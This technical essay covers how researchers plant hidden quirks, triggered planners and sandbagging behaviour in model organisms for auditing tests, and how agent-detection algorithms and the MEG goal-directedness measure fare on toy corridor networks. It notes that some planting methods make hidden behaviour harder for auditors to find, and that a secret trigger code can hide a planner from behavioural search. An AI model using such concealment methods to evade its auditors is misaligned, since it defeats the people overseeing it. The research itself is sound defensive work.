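*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) measured the problem on 33 model organisms made by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, usually on a narrow set of examples. The researchers compared activations before and after fine-tuning on the opening words of unrelated web pages. When they translated the average difference back into words, those words often indicated the subject of the training data. For a model taught false facts about baking, one of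 the words was "culinary". An AI investigator with these readings and up to five exchanges with the models identified the broad training objective in 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% for an investigator with 50 exchanges but no readings. Ordinary chat training left few traces or none, so the organisms were easier to read than a naturally trained model would be.

The researchers attribute the traces to overfitting to a single theme. Mixing an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data reduced the traces so much that no investigator averaged above 2 on a five-point scale. The models also learned the planted facts less firmly, especially the smallest Llama model.

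Later work suggests that dilution, or mixing in unrelated training data, does not reliably make a planted quirk harder to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train 61 organisms to show one of three harmless quirks, such as favouring Italian food. They tuned the training so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often, mostly within six percentage points. They also checked for the quirk on unrelated prompts, where it appeared 0.14% of the time on average and 1% at most. The organisms still differed greatly in how easily interpretability tools could uncover the quirk, and the ranking of training methods changed from one quirk to another. In eight comparisons using a language model trained to answer questions about activations, dilution made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and about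 as easy in four.

Copying a quirk into a new model had a larger effect. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 "student" models on the outputs of models that had quirks, always starting from a different base model. The same tool recovered the quirk from students of trained organisms 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for directly trained organisms. Results in AuditBench also depended on training. The best auditing tool found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned it from documents and had a milder form of training against confessing, but it helped much less with models trained on example conversations.

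This is a reason to plant the same planner in several ways. It could be implemented as hand-written weights, as a network trained to follow its circuit, and as a student network distilled from either. If a detector finds only the hand-written version, it is probably detecting hand-written weights rather than planning.

Some artefacts come from small accidents in the setup. In the game run by Marks and colleagues, one team noticed an invented name, Carlos Mendoza, in a training transcript and searched the rest of the data for it. The search led them to one of the documents about reward-model biases, probably because the language model that wrote the documents kept choosing the same few names. Another team found scratchpad tags that the builders had failed to remove from 44 of about 70,000 transcripts. Such clues would not exist in a naturally trained model, so a detector that relied on them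 would perform better in the test than in practice.

Planting can also damage a model in general. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that most of the organisms it tested had less coherent preferences than the models they came from. Some AuditBench models brought up the fictional AI system from their training documents unprompted. This happened in 15.2% of 18,584 replies from one group, and 41% of a sample of those replies had no connection to the question. A commenter who had worked on AuditBench replied that the affected models were a side project, deliberately trained without reasoning, and that the main results came from other models. Another reader thought much of the evidence was weak, since a model trained to be poetic or flattering can be expected to do worse on a knowledge test, but agreed that the planted quirks are more conspicuous than they should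 be in a good test of auditing. A third commenter, from a small independent team, had found similar leaks in many other public organisms and considered them a particular problem for tests of auditing, because a future deceptive model would not leak in this way. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that narrowly fine-tuned organisms contradict themselves when asked the same thing repeatedly, while leading commercial models are much more consistent. If a planted model's choices shift from one sample to the next, it is hard to say what it was aiming at. The noisy version of P avoids this problem because the builder chose the amount of noise and knows what it was added to.

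Wang and colleagues propose that a valid organism should reliably show the planted behaviour, keep the original model's general abilities, and produce text and activations that look natural compared with the original's. They measured all three on an earlier set of organisms with a hidden rule about whether to buy a car. Those models kept 85.7% of the original's chat-quality score, but only 46.7% on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. Retraining with a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers recovered much of the loss. Mixing in general chat data, the remedy suggested for activation traces, made the reasoning look less natural in all six comparisons on new organisms.

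Their remedy is to average the organism's weights with the original's, with a share q for the organism. In one organism with a planted age bias, the bias held steady down to q = 0.8 and became too weak at 0.6 or below, while accuracy on medical questions recovered from 0.82 of the original's level towards 0.97. Averaging would be risky for a planted planner. A bias can fade gradually, but a planner averaged with other weights might stop comparing actions correctly, so the builder would have to repeat the change of target and the disabling test at every value of q.

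A planner that runs only on a trigger needs to be tested after training to confirm that it still works, since training that silences it the rest of the time may have removed it altogether. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) applies a similar test to models that deliberately miss difficult security flaws, checking whether they can still describe those flaws. None fully passed, partly because the original model could not reliably find the difficult flaws either.

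## Running the causal agent-discovery algorithms on a network

The corridor networks and their answer key can now be used to test a detector. The agent-discovery method of Kenton and colleagues has two main algorithms. The first turns the results of experiments on a system into a causal graph, and the second labels some variables in that graph as decisions and others as utilities. The corridor is small enough to run both algorithms on it by hand.

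### The mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues explain the method with a mouse that starts on the middle square of three and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so with probability p = 0.75 the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slides to the other side. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9. Three variables describe a trial: the choice D, the position X, and the utility U, which is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

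The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it goes right, and 0.30 if it goes left. In general, going right raises this probability by (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is 0.40 here. The product is negative when exactly one of p and q is below one half, so the mouse should switch to going left if it learns that the ice now usually carries it the wrong way or that the cheese is now usually on the left, but not if it learns both.

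D, X and U are ordinary variables, which Kenton and colleagues call object-level. Each has a mechanism variable that sets how it depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is p, the mechanism of U is q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's policy. Arrows run from D to X and from X to U. Arrows also run from p and q to the policy, because the mouse chooses according to the consequences.

An experimenter can intervene at either level. Lifting the mouse into the left-hand square during one trial changes X, and the mouse has no chance to adapt its policy. Making the ice more slippery in every trial, so that the mouse can learn from earlier ones, is a mechanism intervention. The experimenter then measures the new policy by watching many trials after learning has settled.

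### Turning experiments into a labelled graph

The graph-building algorithm uses leave-one-out discovery. To test whether a variable W directly affects a variable V, the experimenter fixes every other variable, sets W to one value and then another, and compares the distributions of V. If the distributions differ under any setting of the other variables, the graph gets an arrow from W to V. The experimenter repeats this for every ordered pair of variables, including mechanisms. The procedure works even if the arrows form a loop, as they can when two firms each adapt their pricing to the other's.

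Each ordinary variable should have exactly one arrow from a mechanism, its own, and no arrow should run from an ordinary variable to a mechanism. If the experiments give any other result, the algorithm stops with an error.

An arrow into the mouse's policy shows that the policy responds to something, but not why. The mouse cares where the ice is only because that affects whether it gets the cheese. The algorithm therefore runs two tests on every arrow between mechanisms. Both rely on cutting, a mechanism intervention that stops a variable from depending on its causes. The paper doesn't name the tests, so the labels here are for convenience.

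- The own-sake test cuts the candidate utility off from everything it directly affects. The arrow passes if the policy still responds to the utility's mechanism.
- The no-effect test cuts the candidate decision off from everything it directly affects. The arrow passes if the policy stops responding.

An arrow that passes both the own-sake test and the no-effect test is a terminal edge. The arrow from q to the mouse's policy is one. It survives the own-sake test because U affects no other variable, so there is nothing to cut. It passes the no-effect test because moving the cheese gives the mouse no reason to change its policy if its position no longer depends on its choice. The arrow from p fails the own-sake test, because once the mouse gets the cheese wherever it stands, it has no reason to care how slippery the ice is.

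The labelling algorithm then marks a variable as a decision if a terminal edge runs into its mechanism, and as a utility if a terminal edge runs out of its mechanism. Every other variable is a chance variable. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent. For the mouse, the algorithm correctly labels D a decision, U a utility and X a chance variable.

### What the theorem guarantees

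Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms return the correct diagram if five assumptions hold. Trained networks can break all of them.

| Assumption | How a network can break it |
|---|---|
| Each agent's decisions and utilities are connected to each other and separate from those of other agents. | Two parts of a network train on the same reward. |
| After any mechanism intervention, every agent adopts the best policy available. | The network makes mistakes in unfamiliar conditions, or its inputs do not carry the change. |
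| An agent always settles ties between equally good policies in the same order. | Small differences in the inputs tip the choice between equal options. |
| Terminal edges run only into the mechanisms of decisions. | A lookup table copied from a planner responds as the planner does. |
| The experimenter can make any variable any deterministic function of its direct causes. | The network works among people or markets that no experimenter controls. |

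The last assumption is useful in the proof that the algorithm never overlooks a decision. Kenton and colleagues set the mechanisms so that the utility copies the decision's value, which is either 0 or 1, and the agent chooses 1. When they invert the copying, the agent chooses 0, and this change of policy reveals the edge. In the corridor, the four landing tables are all the possible functions from two actions to two cells, so the experimenter has every intervention on the landing cell that the proof could require.

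The paper also gives a weaker guarantee under milder conditions. The algorithms will find a decision if the model includes its utility, or a variable through which the decision affects that utility, and if the included variable matters enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter must also have interventions that change the best policy and that the agent can respond to. Under these conditions alone, the algorithms may also report decisions that do not exist.

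### Cases from the paper

If X causes Y, Y causes Z, and nothing in the system adapts, then no mechanism responds to another, so the algorithms correctly report no agents.

In Kenton and colleagues' actor-critic example from reinforcement learning, a critic predicts the reward of each action and an actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. The action leads to a new state and then a reward. The algorithms find two agents. The actor's utility is the prediction for its chosen action, and the critic's utility is highest when the prediction matches the reward. If the way actions lead to states changes, the critic adapts, but the actor does not as long as the critic's policy stays fixed. A plausible diagram that leaves out the actor's agency wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state or the reward. A coarser diagram with only the action, state and reward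 has a single agent pursuing the reward, and Kenton and colleagues consider it accurate too.

The content recommender example shows that one mechanism can respond to another without belonging to a decision. The recommender aims for clicks predicted by a model of the user. If its designers fitted the model to past clicks, a change in how users react to recommendations changes the model's predictions, which in turn changes the recommender's policy. The usual diagram can't represent this link.

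Two examples violate the first assumption and produce errors. In an assistance game, a human and a robot share a utility that depends on the human's preferences, which the robot cannot observe directly. The algorithms merge the two into one agent, so a builder who plants two planners with the same target should expect the algorithms to report only one. In the other example, two agents, here called Alice and Bob, each take an action. Alice's action directly affects Bob's utility but not her own, while Bob's action affects both utilities. Alice's policy can still influence her utility through Bob's response, but the algorithms label her action and her utility as chance variables and so fail to identify her as an agent.

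### Running the algorithms on a frozen network

Kenton and colleagues generally do not count a trained policy with fixed weights as an agent, but the corridor planners are an exception on at least one reading. The landing table is one of their inputs, so their mapping from the cheese's side to an action changes with the table while their weights stay fixed. Larger networks can do something similar. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues note in *Agency from a causal perspective* that people can teach language models some things in the prompt. A test of a frozen network therefore requires each intervention to appear in the network's inputs.

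The experimenter first chooses the variables. Kenton and colleagues recommend variables that the experimenter can clearly measure and set, that cover every possible outcome, and for which no value of one logically rules out a value of another. The three obvious variables in the corridor are the cheese's side S, the action D and the landing cell X. "Landing on the cheese" would be a poor addition because X and S together fix its value. "Reward paid" is acceptable because the experimenter can pay or withhold the reward whatever happens in the corridor.

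The next step is to choose the mechanisms. D's mechanism is the network's policy, and the landing table can serve as X's mechanism. The experimenter must write this choice down before running anything, because it affects the result more than any other step.

Each mechanism intervention must then change the environment and the network's inputs together. If the experimenter reverses the corridor but the inputs still describe the normal table, P plays the cheese's side just as R does, and the algorithm finds no agent. Changing only the inputs would make P respond to a corridor that does not exist. That would still show that P plans, but the measured landing cells would no longer match the table.

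The experimenter next measures the network's policy under each intervention and runs both tests. Comparing raw counts can make an unchanged policy look like a response. A network that tosses a coin under both "always left" and "always right" has the same policy in each, but in 20 trials of each it plays left equally often only about one time in eight. A literal comparison would therefore usually detect a "response", so the network would fail the no-effect test and the experimenter would miss the planner. The experimenter should use a statistical test with a threshold fixed in advance or, better, read the action probabilities directly from the network's output. With enough trials, ordinary noise does little harm. A version of P that picks the better action 70% of the time still shifts from mostly left to mostly right when the table is reversed.

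Finally, the experimenter reads the decisions and utilities from the terminal edges and compares them with the answer key.

### The corridor results

Working through the algorithms by hand from the definitions of the four networks gives the results below. Suppose first that only the landing table counts as a mechanism and the cheese's side is an ordinary observation. When the table changes from normal to reversed, P and Q change their policies, but R and K do not. The arrows from the table to P's and Q's policies pass the own-sake test because X affects nothing further in the model. They also pass the no-effect test because both planners toss the same fair coin under "always left" and "always right". The algorithm labels D a decision and X a utility in both planners, and finds no decision in R or K.

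The arrow from S to D does not distinguish the planners either. All four networks get this arrow, even though Q ignores the cheese, because the algorithm also tries replacing the policy with other rules, including ones that use S. The algorithm finds both planners, but it gives P and Q identical graphs because no variable in the model represents P's real utility, which depends on both X and S. Kenton and colleagues point out that when a utility is missing from the model, its direct causes in the model are labelled as utilities instead.

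Adding the reward does not help. If the experimenter starts rewarding the networks for avoiding the cheese, P still goes to the cheese because it has no input for the reward. The algorithm therefore draws no arrow from the reward's mechanism to P's policy and labels the reward a chance variable. Both results are correct, since P's target is fixed in its weights, but an experimenter who varied only the reward would conclude that P contains no agent.

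If the table is instead treated as an ordinary observation, like the cheese's side, a policy is a rule from both inputs to an action, and each frozen network has one fixed rule. Changing how often each table occurs does not alter that rule, and neither does changing the corridor so that the tables no longer describe it correctly, since the networks cannot detect the mismatch. The algorithm therefore finds no agents in any of the four networks and misses both planners, although the networks behave exactly as before.

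A third option is to treat both inputs as mechanisms, which makes the corridor resemble the mouse on ice. The ordinary variables are the action, the landing cell and whether the network gets the cheese. The own-sake test for the landing cell requires making getting the cheese independent of where the network lands, for example by removing the cheese. In the hand-written P, the input S = 0 can mean "no cheese". Both actions then score 0 under every table, so P chooses at random and stops responding to the table. The arrow from the table fails the own-sake test, while the arrow from the cheese's location passes both tests, so getting the cheese is P's utility. Q responds to the table with or without cheese, so its utility is the landing cell. R follows the cheese even when both actions lead to the same cell, so it fails the no-effect test.

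| Inputs treated as mechanisms | P | Q | R | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing table only | agent, utility: landing cell | agent, utility: landing cell | no agent | no agent |
| Neither | no agent | no agent | no agent | no agent |
| Both, with a "no cheese" input | agent, utility: getting the cheese | agent, utility: landing cell | no agent | no agent |

When both inputs are treated as mechanisms, the algorithm matches the answer key on every network. It identifies only the variable a planner optimizes, though, so a planner built to land right would get the same graph as Q. The measured policies distinguish the two planners, since one always lands left and the other right when the table allows it, but the graph omits this information.

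### Why ties matter

A builder could change how Q breaks ties, so that when both actions lead to the same cell, Q plays the action named after that cell. Q would still compare its actions and prefer to land left, but it would play left under "always left" and right under "always right". Because its policy would respond to the table even when its actions make no difference, Q would fail the no-effect test and the algorithm would miss it.

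Removing the no-effect test would be a poor remedy, because the test correctly rejects some networks that do no planning. One example is an "echo" network with a single connection, which looks up where the action "left" leads and plays the action of that name. It plays left under the normal table and right under the reversed one, so it always lands left, like Q. Its answers match those of the altered Q on all eight inputs, so no method that relies on behaviour can distinguish the two. The assumption about ties lets the theorem hold by ruling out the altered Q, but an experimenter would still need to establish whether a particular network satisfies that assumption.

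### Including the training process

Kenton and colleagues suggest testing a network together with the training process that created it. To do this, the experimenter would retrain from scratch under each landing table and compare the resulting policies. Suppose training on the normal table, with a reward for reaching the cheese, produced R. The same training on the reversed table would produce a network that plays the opposite side, and training with a different reward would produce yet another policy. The algorithm would then identify an agent whose utility is the reward.

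This answer makes sense for the training process, but it no longer separates R from P, since training for the same reward could have produced either. It also gives the reward the trainers chose, which they already know. If a network has learned a different target, as the maze network might have if it heads for red things, only a test of the finished network can reveal it. With retraining, every intervention also requires at least one training run, and probably several, because training is partly random.

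### What counts as a mechanism

MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. The same causal model can be written with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent in one version but not the other. Their example is a mouse that sees which side the cheese is on and moves. The same problem occurs with an actual network in the corridor, where relabelling the landing table stops the algorithm from finding either planner, although the weights and behaviour stay the same. MEG avoids the problem because it needs no mechanism labels.

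Kenton and colleagues partly anticipate this by saying that decisions and utilities exist only relative to a frame, the set of variables chosen to model the system. Their example uses a designer's blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. A modeller who includes all three finds that the blueprint is a decision made to get correct readings. Without the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and without the correctness of the readings, it becomes the utility. Each description is reasonable, but the example is about which variables to include, whereas MacDermott and colleagues ask which of those variables are mechanisms.

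In the comments on Kenton and colleagues' forum post, Ryan Carey asked how to divide the variables of a physical system. Tom Everitt pointed him to an appendix that derives the division from repeated play. In the example, a program repeatedly picks an arm of a slot machine, and its policy in each round depends on what it won before. Collapsing the rounds into one leaves a policy that responds to the machine's payout rule, which is then a mechanism.

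This works well for a system that learns between rounds, but a frozen network carries nothing over from one round to the next, and P responds to a new landing table immediately. Whether the table counts as a mechanism then depends on how long the experimenter leaves it in place, which makes no difference to P. A critic in the longer discussion of Kenton and colleagues' post raised a similar problem, that an agent that can reflect may change its policy after a single event. The graph would then need an arrow from an ordinary variable to a mechanism, which the algorithm treats as an error. *Agency from a causal perspective* suggests allowing mechanism interventions at several timescales, which would suit P better, but does not work out the details.

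Carey also asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Everitt replied that it reflects an agentic decision by evolution, just as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He hoped to define "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. P seems closer to that idea than R does, but the published algorithm does not distinguish proper agents from systems that inherit their agency.

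For planted networks, it is enough for the experimenter to apply the same labels to every network, treating each input that describes an action's outcome or the target's location as a mechanism. This convention follows from the definition of a planner, which compares actions by their predicted outcomes. It doesn't refute the objection, because the experimenter has to know which inputs these are, and that may be unclear in a language model's prompt.

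### How many interventions the method needs

Followed literally, leave-one-out discovery leaves out one variable at a time and tries every setting of the rest. With n ordinary variables, n mechanisms and k possible values for each, this takes 2n × k^(2n − 1) experiments. With two values each, that is 192 experiments for three ordinary variables, 5,120 for five and about 10.5 million for ten. Mechanisms usually have more than two values. A two-valued variable with m two-valued causes has 2^(2^m) possible deterministic mechanisms, which is 4 for one cause, 256 for three and over 4 billion for five. The corridor with S, D, X and their mechanisms takes 640 experiments in full.

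Most of these experiments are unnecessary if the experimenter wrote the simulation. The table does not respond to anything, so the experimenter only needs to test what the network's policy responds to. Four tables and two cheese sides make eight inputs, and the "no cheese" option raises this to 12. But each additional variable that might matter multiplies the number of inputs. For the planner that stays inactive until it receives a secret 20-digit binary code, testing every possible code multiplies the number of settings by 1,048,576. Without the right code, the algorithm finds a constant policy like K's.

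Zachary Kenton estimated in the forum discussion that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, though he said he had not considered this in great detail. The number of pairs to check grows at that rate, so the estimate holds only if a few settings per pair are enough. Sampling the settings can cause both misses and false positives. In the search for arrows, an untried setting can only hide an arrow, but in the no-effect test it can leave a false terminal edge in place.

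Randomising several variables at once reduces the number of experiments needed. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) proved in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* that log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough to find all causal relations among N variables if each experiment can randomise any number of them. For 64 variables this is 7 experiments, compared with 63 when each randomises only one. The result assumes no hidden variables, selection bias or feedback loops, and each experiment may still need many trials. Kenton and colleagues suggest a method of this kind only for the ordinary variables, because mechanisms can form loops. Mokhtarian and Salehkaleybar (2022) explain in *A Unified Experiment Design Approach for Cyclic and Acyclic Causal Models* that with loops, observation alone may not show which variables are linked, and intervening on a variable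 may not settle the direction of all its arrows. Their design handles systems with or without loops and is close to the best possible in the worst case. A single frozen network in a simulation that does not adapt to it has no such loops, so the more efficient methods that assume no loops should work there.

Everitt did not think the resources the algorithms need mattered much. He thought that running "a magical algorithm that lists all the agents in your environment" is not yet possible, and that the work is valuable because the experiment could be run in principle, which makes arguments about agents more precise.

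### Later work

Later work has developed the definitions but, as far as is known, has not run the algorithms on a trained network. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) gives a graphical criterion for which mechanism arrows should appear when every agent plays its best response. A builder can use such a criterion to predict the graph from the answer key, then compare the prediction with the measured graph. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an agent as a map from interventions to policies, and calls an agent robustly capable if its policy is optimal after every change in the environment. The policies measured in the corridor test form such a map. R and K also have maps, but theirs return the same policy after every intervention, so the definition describes how a system responds and does not detect planners.

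Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, change the definition more substantially. They treat utilities as functions of the variables in the graph rather than as variables themselves. An agent is a variable whose policy is a best response to a given utility function in every context. Any variable is trivially an agent for a constant utility, so they call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes between at least two contexts. They also prove that the single-agent view of the actor-critic system, which Kenton and colleagues had proposed without proof, is a valid simplification of the two-agent view.

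One study simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total to test whether treating each country as one agent predicts how pollution changes when citizens' preferences change. Under a voting scheme called Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, the prediction error was 95.0% lower than that of a baseline that assumed no change. It was 88.6% lower under median voting and 9.3% higher when a randomly chosen citizen decided. This test uses interventions to give a graded measure of agency, while Kenton and colleagues' labels are yes-or-no.

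Their definition of an agent also treats the corridor networks differently. If the utility is 1 for landing on the cheese and 0 otherwise, P is an agent for it and Q is not, since Q plays left under the normal table even when the cheese is on the right. If the utility is 1 for landing left and 0 otherwise, Q is an agent for it and P is not. The definition therefore distinguishes the two targets with only the landing table as a mechanism, provided that someone has proposed the right utility functions. R and K are only trivial agents, because they never change their policies. However, the definition accepts any choice in a tie, so the altered Q and the echo network both count as non-trivial agents for landing left, while Kenton and colleagues' algorithm rejects both.

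## Computing maximum entropy goal-directedness on a network

The agent-discovery algorithms gave three different sets of answers for the corridor networks, depending on which inputs the experimenter labelled as mechanisms. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), the measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose, doesn't need these labels. The experimenter supplies a policy and a candidate goal, and MEG measures how much better the goal predicts the policy's actions than a uniform guess does. The hardest part of computing MEG is deciding what behaviour a goal predicts.

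### From a goal to a prediction

A clumsy mouse may want cheese just as much as one that always gets it, but a measure that compared behavior only with a flawless policy would underrate the clumsy mouse's goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues therefore derive a family of predictions from each goal. For each expected utility that some policy could reach, they take the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible. This applies the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes set out in 1957, of preferring the distribution that fits the known facts and adds the fewest assumptions.

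Entropy measures how random a policy is. It is the average of −log π(d | s), where π(d | s) is the probability that the policy takes action d after observing s. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat. A policy that always takes the same action in the same situation has an entropy of 0, and a policy that always chooses between two actions with equal probability has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

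For a single decision, the most random policy at a given level of success takes only a few lines to derive. Let u(d, s) be the expected utility of action d after observation s. Lagrange's method for constrained maximisation attaches a multiplier β to the condition that expected utility has the chosen value, and a multiplier μ(s) to the condition that the probabilities after each observation add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(d | s) to zero gives

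−log π(d | s) − 1 + β·u(d, s) + μ(s) = 0

and solving for π gives

π_β(d | s) = exp(β·u(d, s)) / Σ exp(β·u(d′, s))

where the sum runs over all available actions d′. The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the policy chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows it settles on the best action. Negative values favour the worst action. Because a single β covers every observation, the formula implies that an agent makes expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. Real networks need not err in this way, which causes trouble later on.

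### Scoring the prediction

MacDermott and colleagues grade a prediction by its log score, the logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the policy actually took. A certain and correct prediction scores 0, and the score falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. MEG is the average log score of the best prediction in the family, minus the score of a uniform guess:

MEG = max over β of the average of [log π_β(d | s) − log(1/|D|)]

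Here |D| is the number of available actions, and the average is over the situations and actions that the policy itself produces. If the policy makes several decisions, their terms are added together.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees which side the cheese is on and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction also gives the cheese's side a probability of 0.8, so e^β / (e^β + e^−β) = 0.8, which makes e^2β equal to 4 and β equal to log 2. Its average log score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess scores log ½ = −0.69, so MEG is 0.19. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best prediction is certain and scores 0, so MEG is 0.69. (The paper labels the clumsy mouse's policy as the one with utility 0.8, but 0.8 is its success rate, and its expected utility is 0.6.)

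MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. On this reading, 0.19 nats a trial adds up to about 3.85 nats over 20 trials, so the fitted prediction typically gives the observed decisions about 47 times the probability that the uniform guess does. Larger decision problems offer more opportunities to collect evidence, so their scores can be higher.

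### Fitting the rationality parameter

The log of π_β(d | s) is β·u(d, s) minus a term that depends only on β and s. Differentiating by β and averaging over the network's behaviour gives a simple slope:

slope = (expected utility of the network) − (expected utility of π_β)

β should rise if the network's average utility is higher than the model's, and fall if it is lower. The average score is a concave function of β, so it has no false peaks and a series of small uphill steps finds the maximum. For the clumsy mouse, starting at β = 0 with a step size of 1, the first three steps take β to 0.60, 0.66 and 0.68 on the way to 0.69. For the perfect mouse, β rises forever, but the score still converges, and at β = 3 it is already 0.691 against a limit of 0.693.

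At the maximum the slope is zero, so the best prediction achieves exactly as much utility as the network does. The paper doesn't spell this out, but it follows that for a known utility function, MEG depends on the network's policy only through its expected utility. MEG is the minimum amount of randomness a policy must give up to achieve that utility. Two networks with the same average success therefore get the same score, even if one is erratic and the other fails in a perfectly regular pattern.

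### Soft value iteration for many decisions

A network walking through a maze makes a series of decisions, and each one affects which choices come later. For a Markov decision process, MacDermott and colleagues prove that every attainable expected utility still has exactly one most-random policy, and they compute it with soft value iteration, an algorithm due to Brian Ziebart. It starts at the final step, n, and works backwards:

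Q_n(d, s) = expected utility at step n

Q_t(d, s) = expected value of [utility at step t + (1/β) log Σ exp(β·Q_t+1(d′, s′))]

The policy at each step follows the same exponential formula as before, with Q in place of u. As Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this is value iteration, the textbook method for finding the best policy, with a soft maximum in place of the hard one. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, the hard maximum is 1. The soft maximum is 1.31 at β = 1, because it also counts the policy's randomness, and almost exactly 1 at β = 10.

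The entropy in this calculation covers only the randomness of the actions, given what the system knows when it acts. Gleave and Toyer warn that maximising the entropy of the whole course of events would bias the policy towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky results. In a windy corridor beside a cliff, for instance, the randomness of the wind would count in a policy's favour.

When the utility is known, the experimenter starts with a guess for β. They run soft value iteration to get π_β, measure the expected utility of both π_β and the network in the environment, and move β by the difference, repeating these steps until β or the score settles. MEG is the final log score minus the log score of the uniform guess.

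### Properties, and a faulty proof

A utility function usually has no natural units, so a measure of goal-directedness should not change if someone doubles every utility or adds 5 to each. MEG does not change, because the most random policy that earns u on one scale is also the most random policy that earns a·u + b on the new one, so the family of predictions stays the same. MacDermott and colleagues adapted this family from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. They show why they could not use its usual formula, which in effect fixes β at 1. Under that formula, doubling the utility raises the log score of a mouse that always gets the cheese from −0.13 to −0.018, so the mouse would look more goal-directed after a change of units. For the clumsy mouse, by my calculation, doubling lowers the score from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than a uniform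 guess.

The factor a may also be negative, which is a drawback because a goal and its exact opposite then produce the same family of predictions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese therefore scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely a performance is to have happened by accident. They also suggest fixing it by multiplying the score by −1 whenever the policy does worse than random. The measure in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what its capabilities would allow, and is negative when the agent does worse than random.

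MEG lies between 0 and the sum of log |D| over all decisions. The lower limit holds because the family of predictions always includes the uniform policy, so the best prediction does at least as well as a uniform guess. The upper limit holds because no probability exceeds 1, so no log score exceeds 0. A policy reaches this upper limit if it is the only optimal policy, or the only worst one.

An early version of the paper had an incorrect proof of the lower bound. A reader pointed out online that log scores have no lower bound, which invalidated the argument. MacDermott agreed, and the proof given above is the corrected one. The same reader was uneasy that the upper bound depends on there being only one optimal policy. MacDermott replied that the measure should work this way, because following one of many optimal policies is weaker evidence of a goal. If a utility function gives everything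 the same value, every policy is optimal and all should score 0. MacDermott also recalled, without a proof to hand, that MEG increases as a policy's utility moves away from that of random behaviour in either direction. This is correct, because the score for each β is linear in expected utility, and the maximum of a set of linear functions is convex. The minimum is 0, at the utility of the uniform policy.

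MEG is also 0 for any utility function the system cannot affect. If every policy earns the same utility, the family of maximum entropy predictions contains only the uniform policy. A corridor network therefore scores 0 for the goal of having the cheese on the left, because it cannot move the cheese. Dennett's lectern also scores 0 if it can only stay put, because with one option the score is log 1 = 0. If the modeller instead gives it five possible positions, it scores log 5, or 1.61 nats, for the goal of staying at the centre.

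### When the goal is unknown

Experimenters often have no specific utility function in mind. MacDermott and colleagues mention a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown direction. They define MEG for a class of utility functions as the highest score of any function in the class. An experimenter can also name a set of target variables, and MEG is then the highest score over all utility functions of those variables. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, scale invariance leaves only three cases to check, in which the utility function favours cheese, favours no cheese, or is indifferent.

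The target variables should include any variable that specifies which outcome the system should aim for. For example, MacDermott and colleagues describe agents that take an instruction as input, whose goal-directedness can be detected only if the instruction is among the targets. Likewise, the targets for planner P in the corridor should include the cheese's side.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that MEG for a set of intermediate variables is at least as high as MEG for a later variable, provided the decisions carry no further information about the later variable once the intermediate ones are known. The proof gives each intermediate outcome the average utility of whatever follows it. Every policy then has the same expected utility under the new utility function as under the old one, so every prediction available for the later variable is also available for the intermediate ones. MacDermott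 and colleagues call such intermediate outcomes pseudo-terminal goals, and note that an agent that is goal-directed towards what happens next week must also be goal-directed towards what happens tomorrow.

This limits how precisely MEG can identify a planted network's target. If a dispenser usually releases a food pellet when a planner lands on the left, a planner built to get pellets scores at least as high for landing left as for getting pellets. The condition fails for P and the cheese, because the cheese's side influences both P's action and whether P lands on the cheese. So when the two sides are equally likely, P can score 0.69 for the cheese and 0 for its landing cell.

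To search a large class, the paper represents the utility function itself as a neural network with parameters θ and adjusts θ and β together. The printed algorithm contains what looks like a misprint, which also appears in the conference version by MacDermott and colleagues. Its eighth line sets θ to β plus a step, where it should set θ to θ plus a step. The line can't be right as printed, because β is one number and θ is thousands. The step also omits a factor of β, since differentiating the log score by θ gives the printed expression multiplied by β. The omission changes only the length of the step when β is positive, but when β is negative the step would lower the log score. An implementation can avoid this by keeping β positive, which does not restrict the search if the class contains the negative of each of its utility functions.

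This search gives a lower bound on MEG, because MEG is the highest score of any utility function in the class and the search may not find the function that achieves it. When the utility function is a neural network, the search can stop at a local maximum below the highest score. The network may also be unable to represent some functions of the target variables. If the experimenter estimates the soft values by sampling, the lower bound is itself approximate.

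### What the CliffWorld tests found

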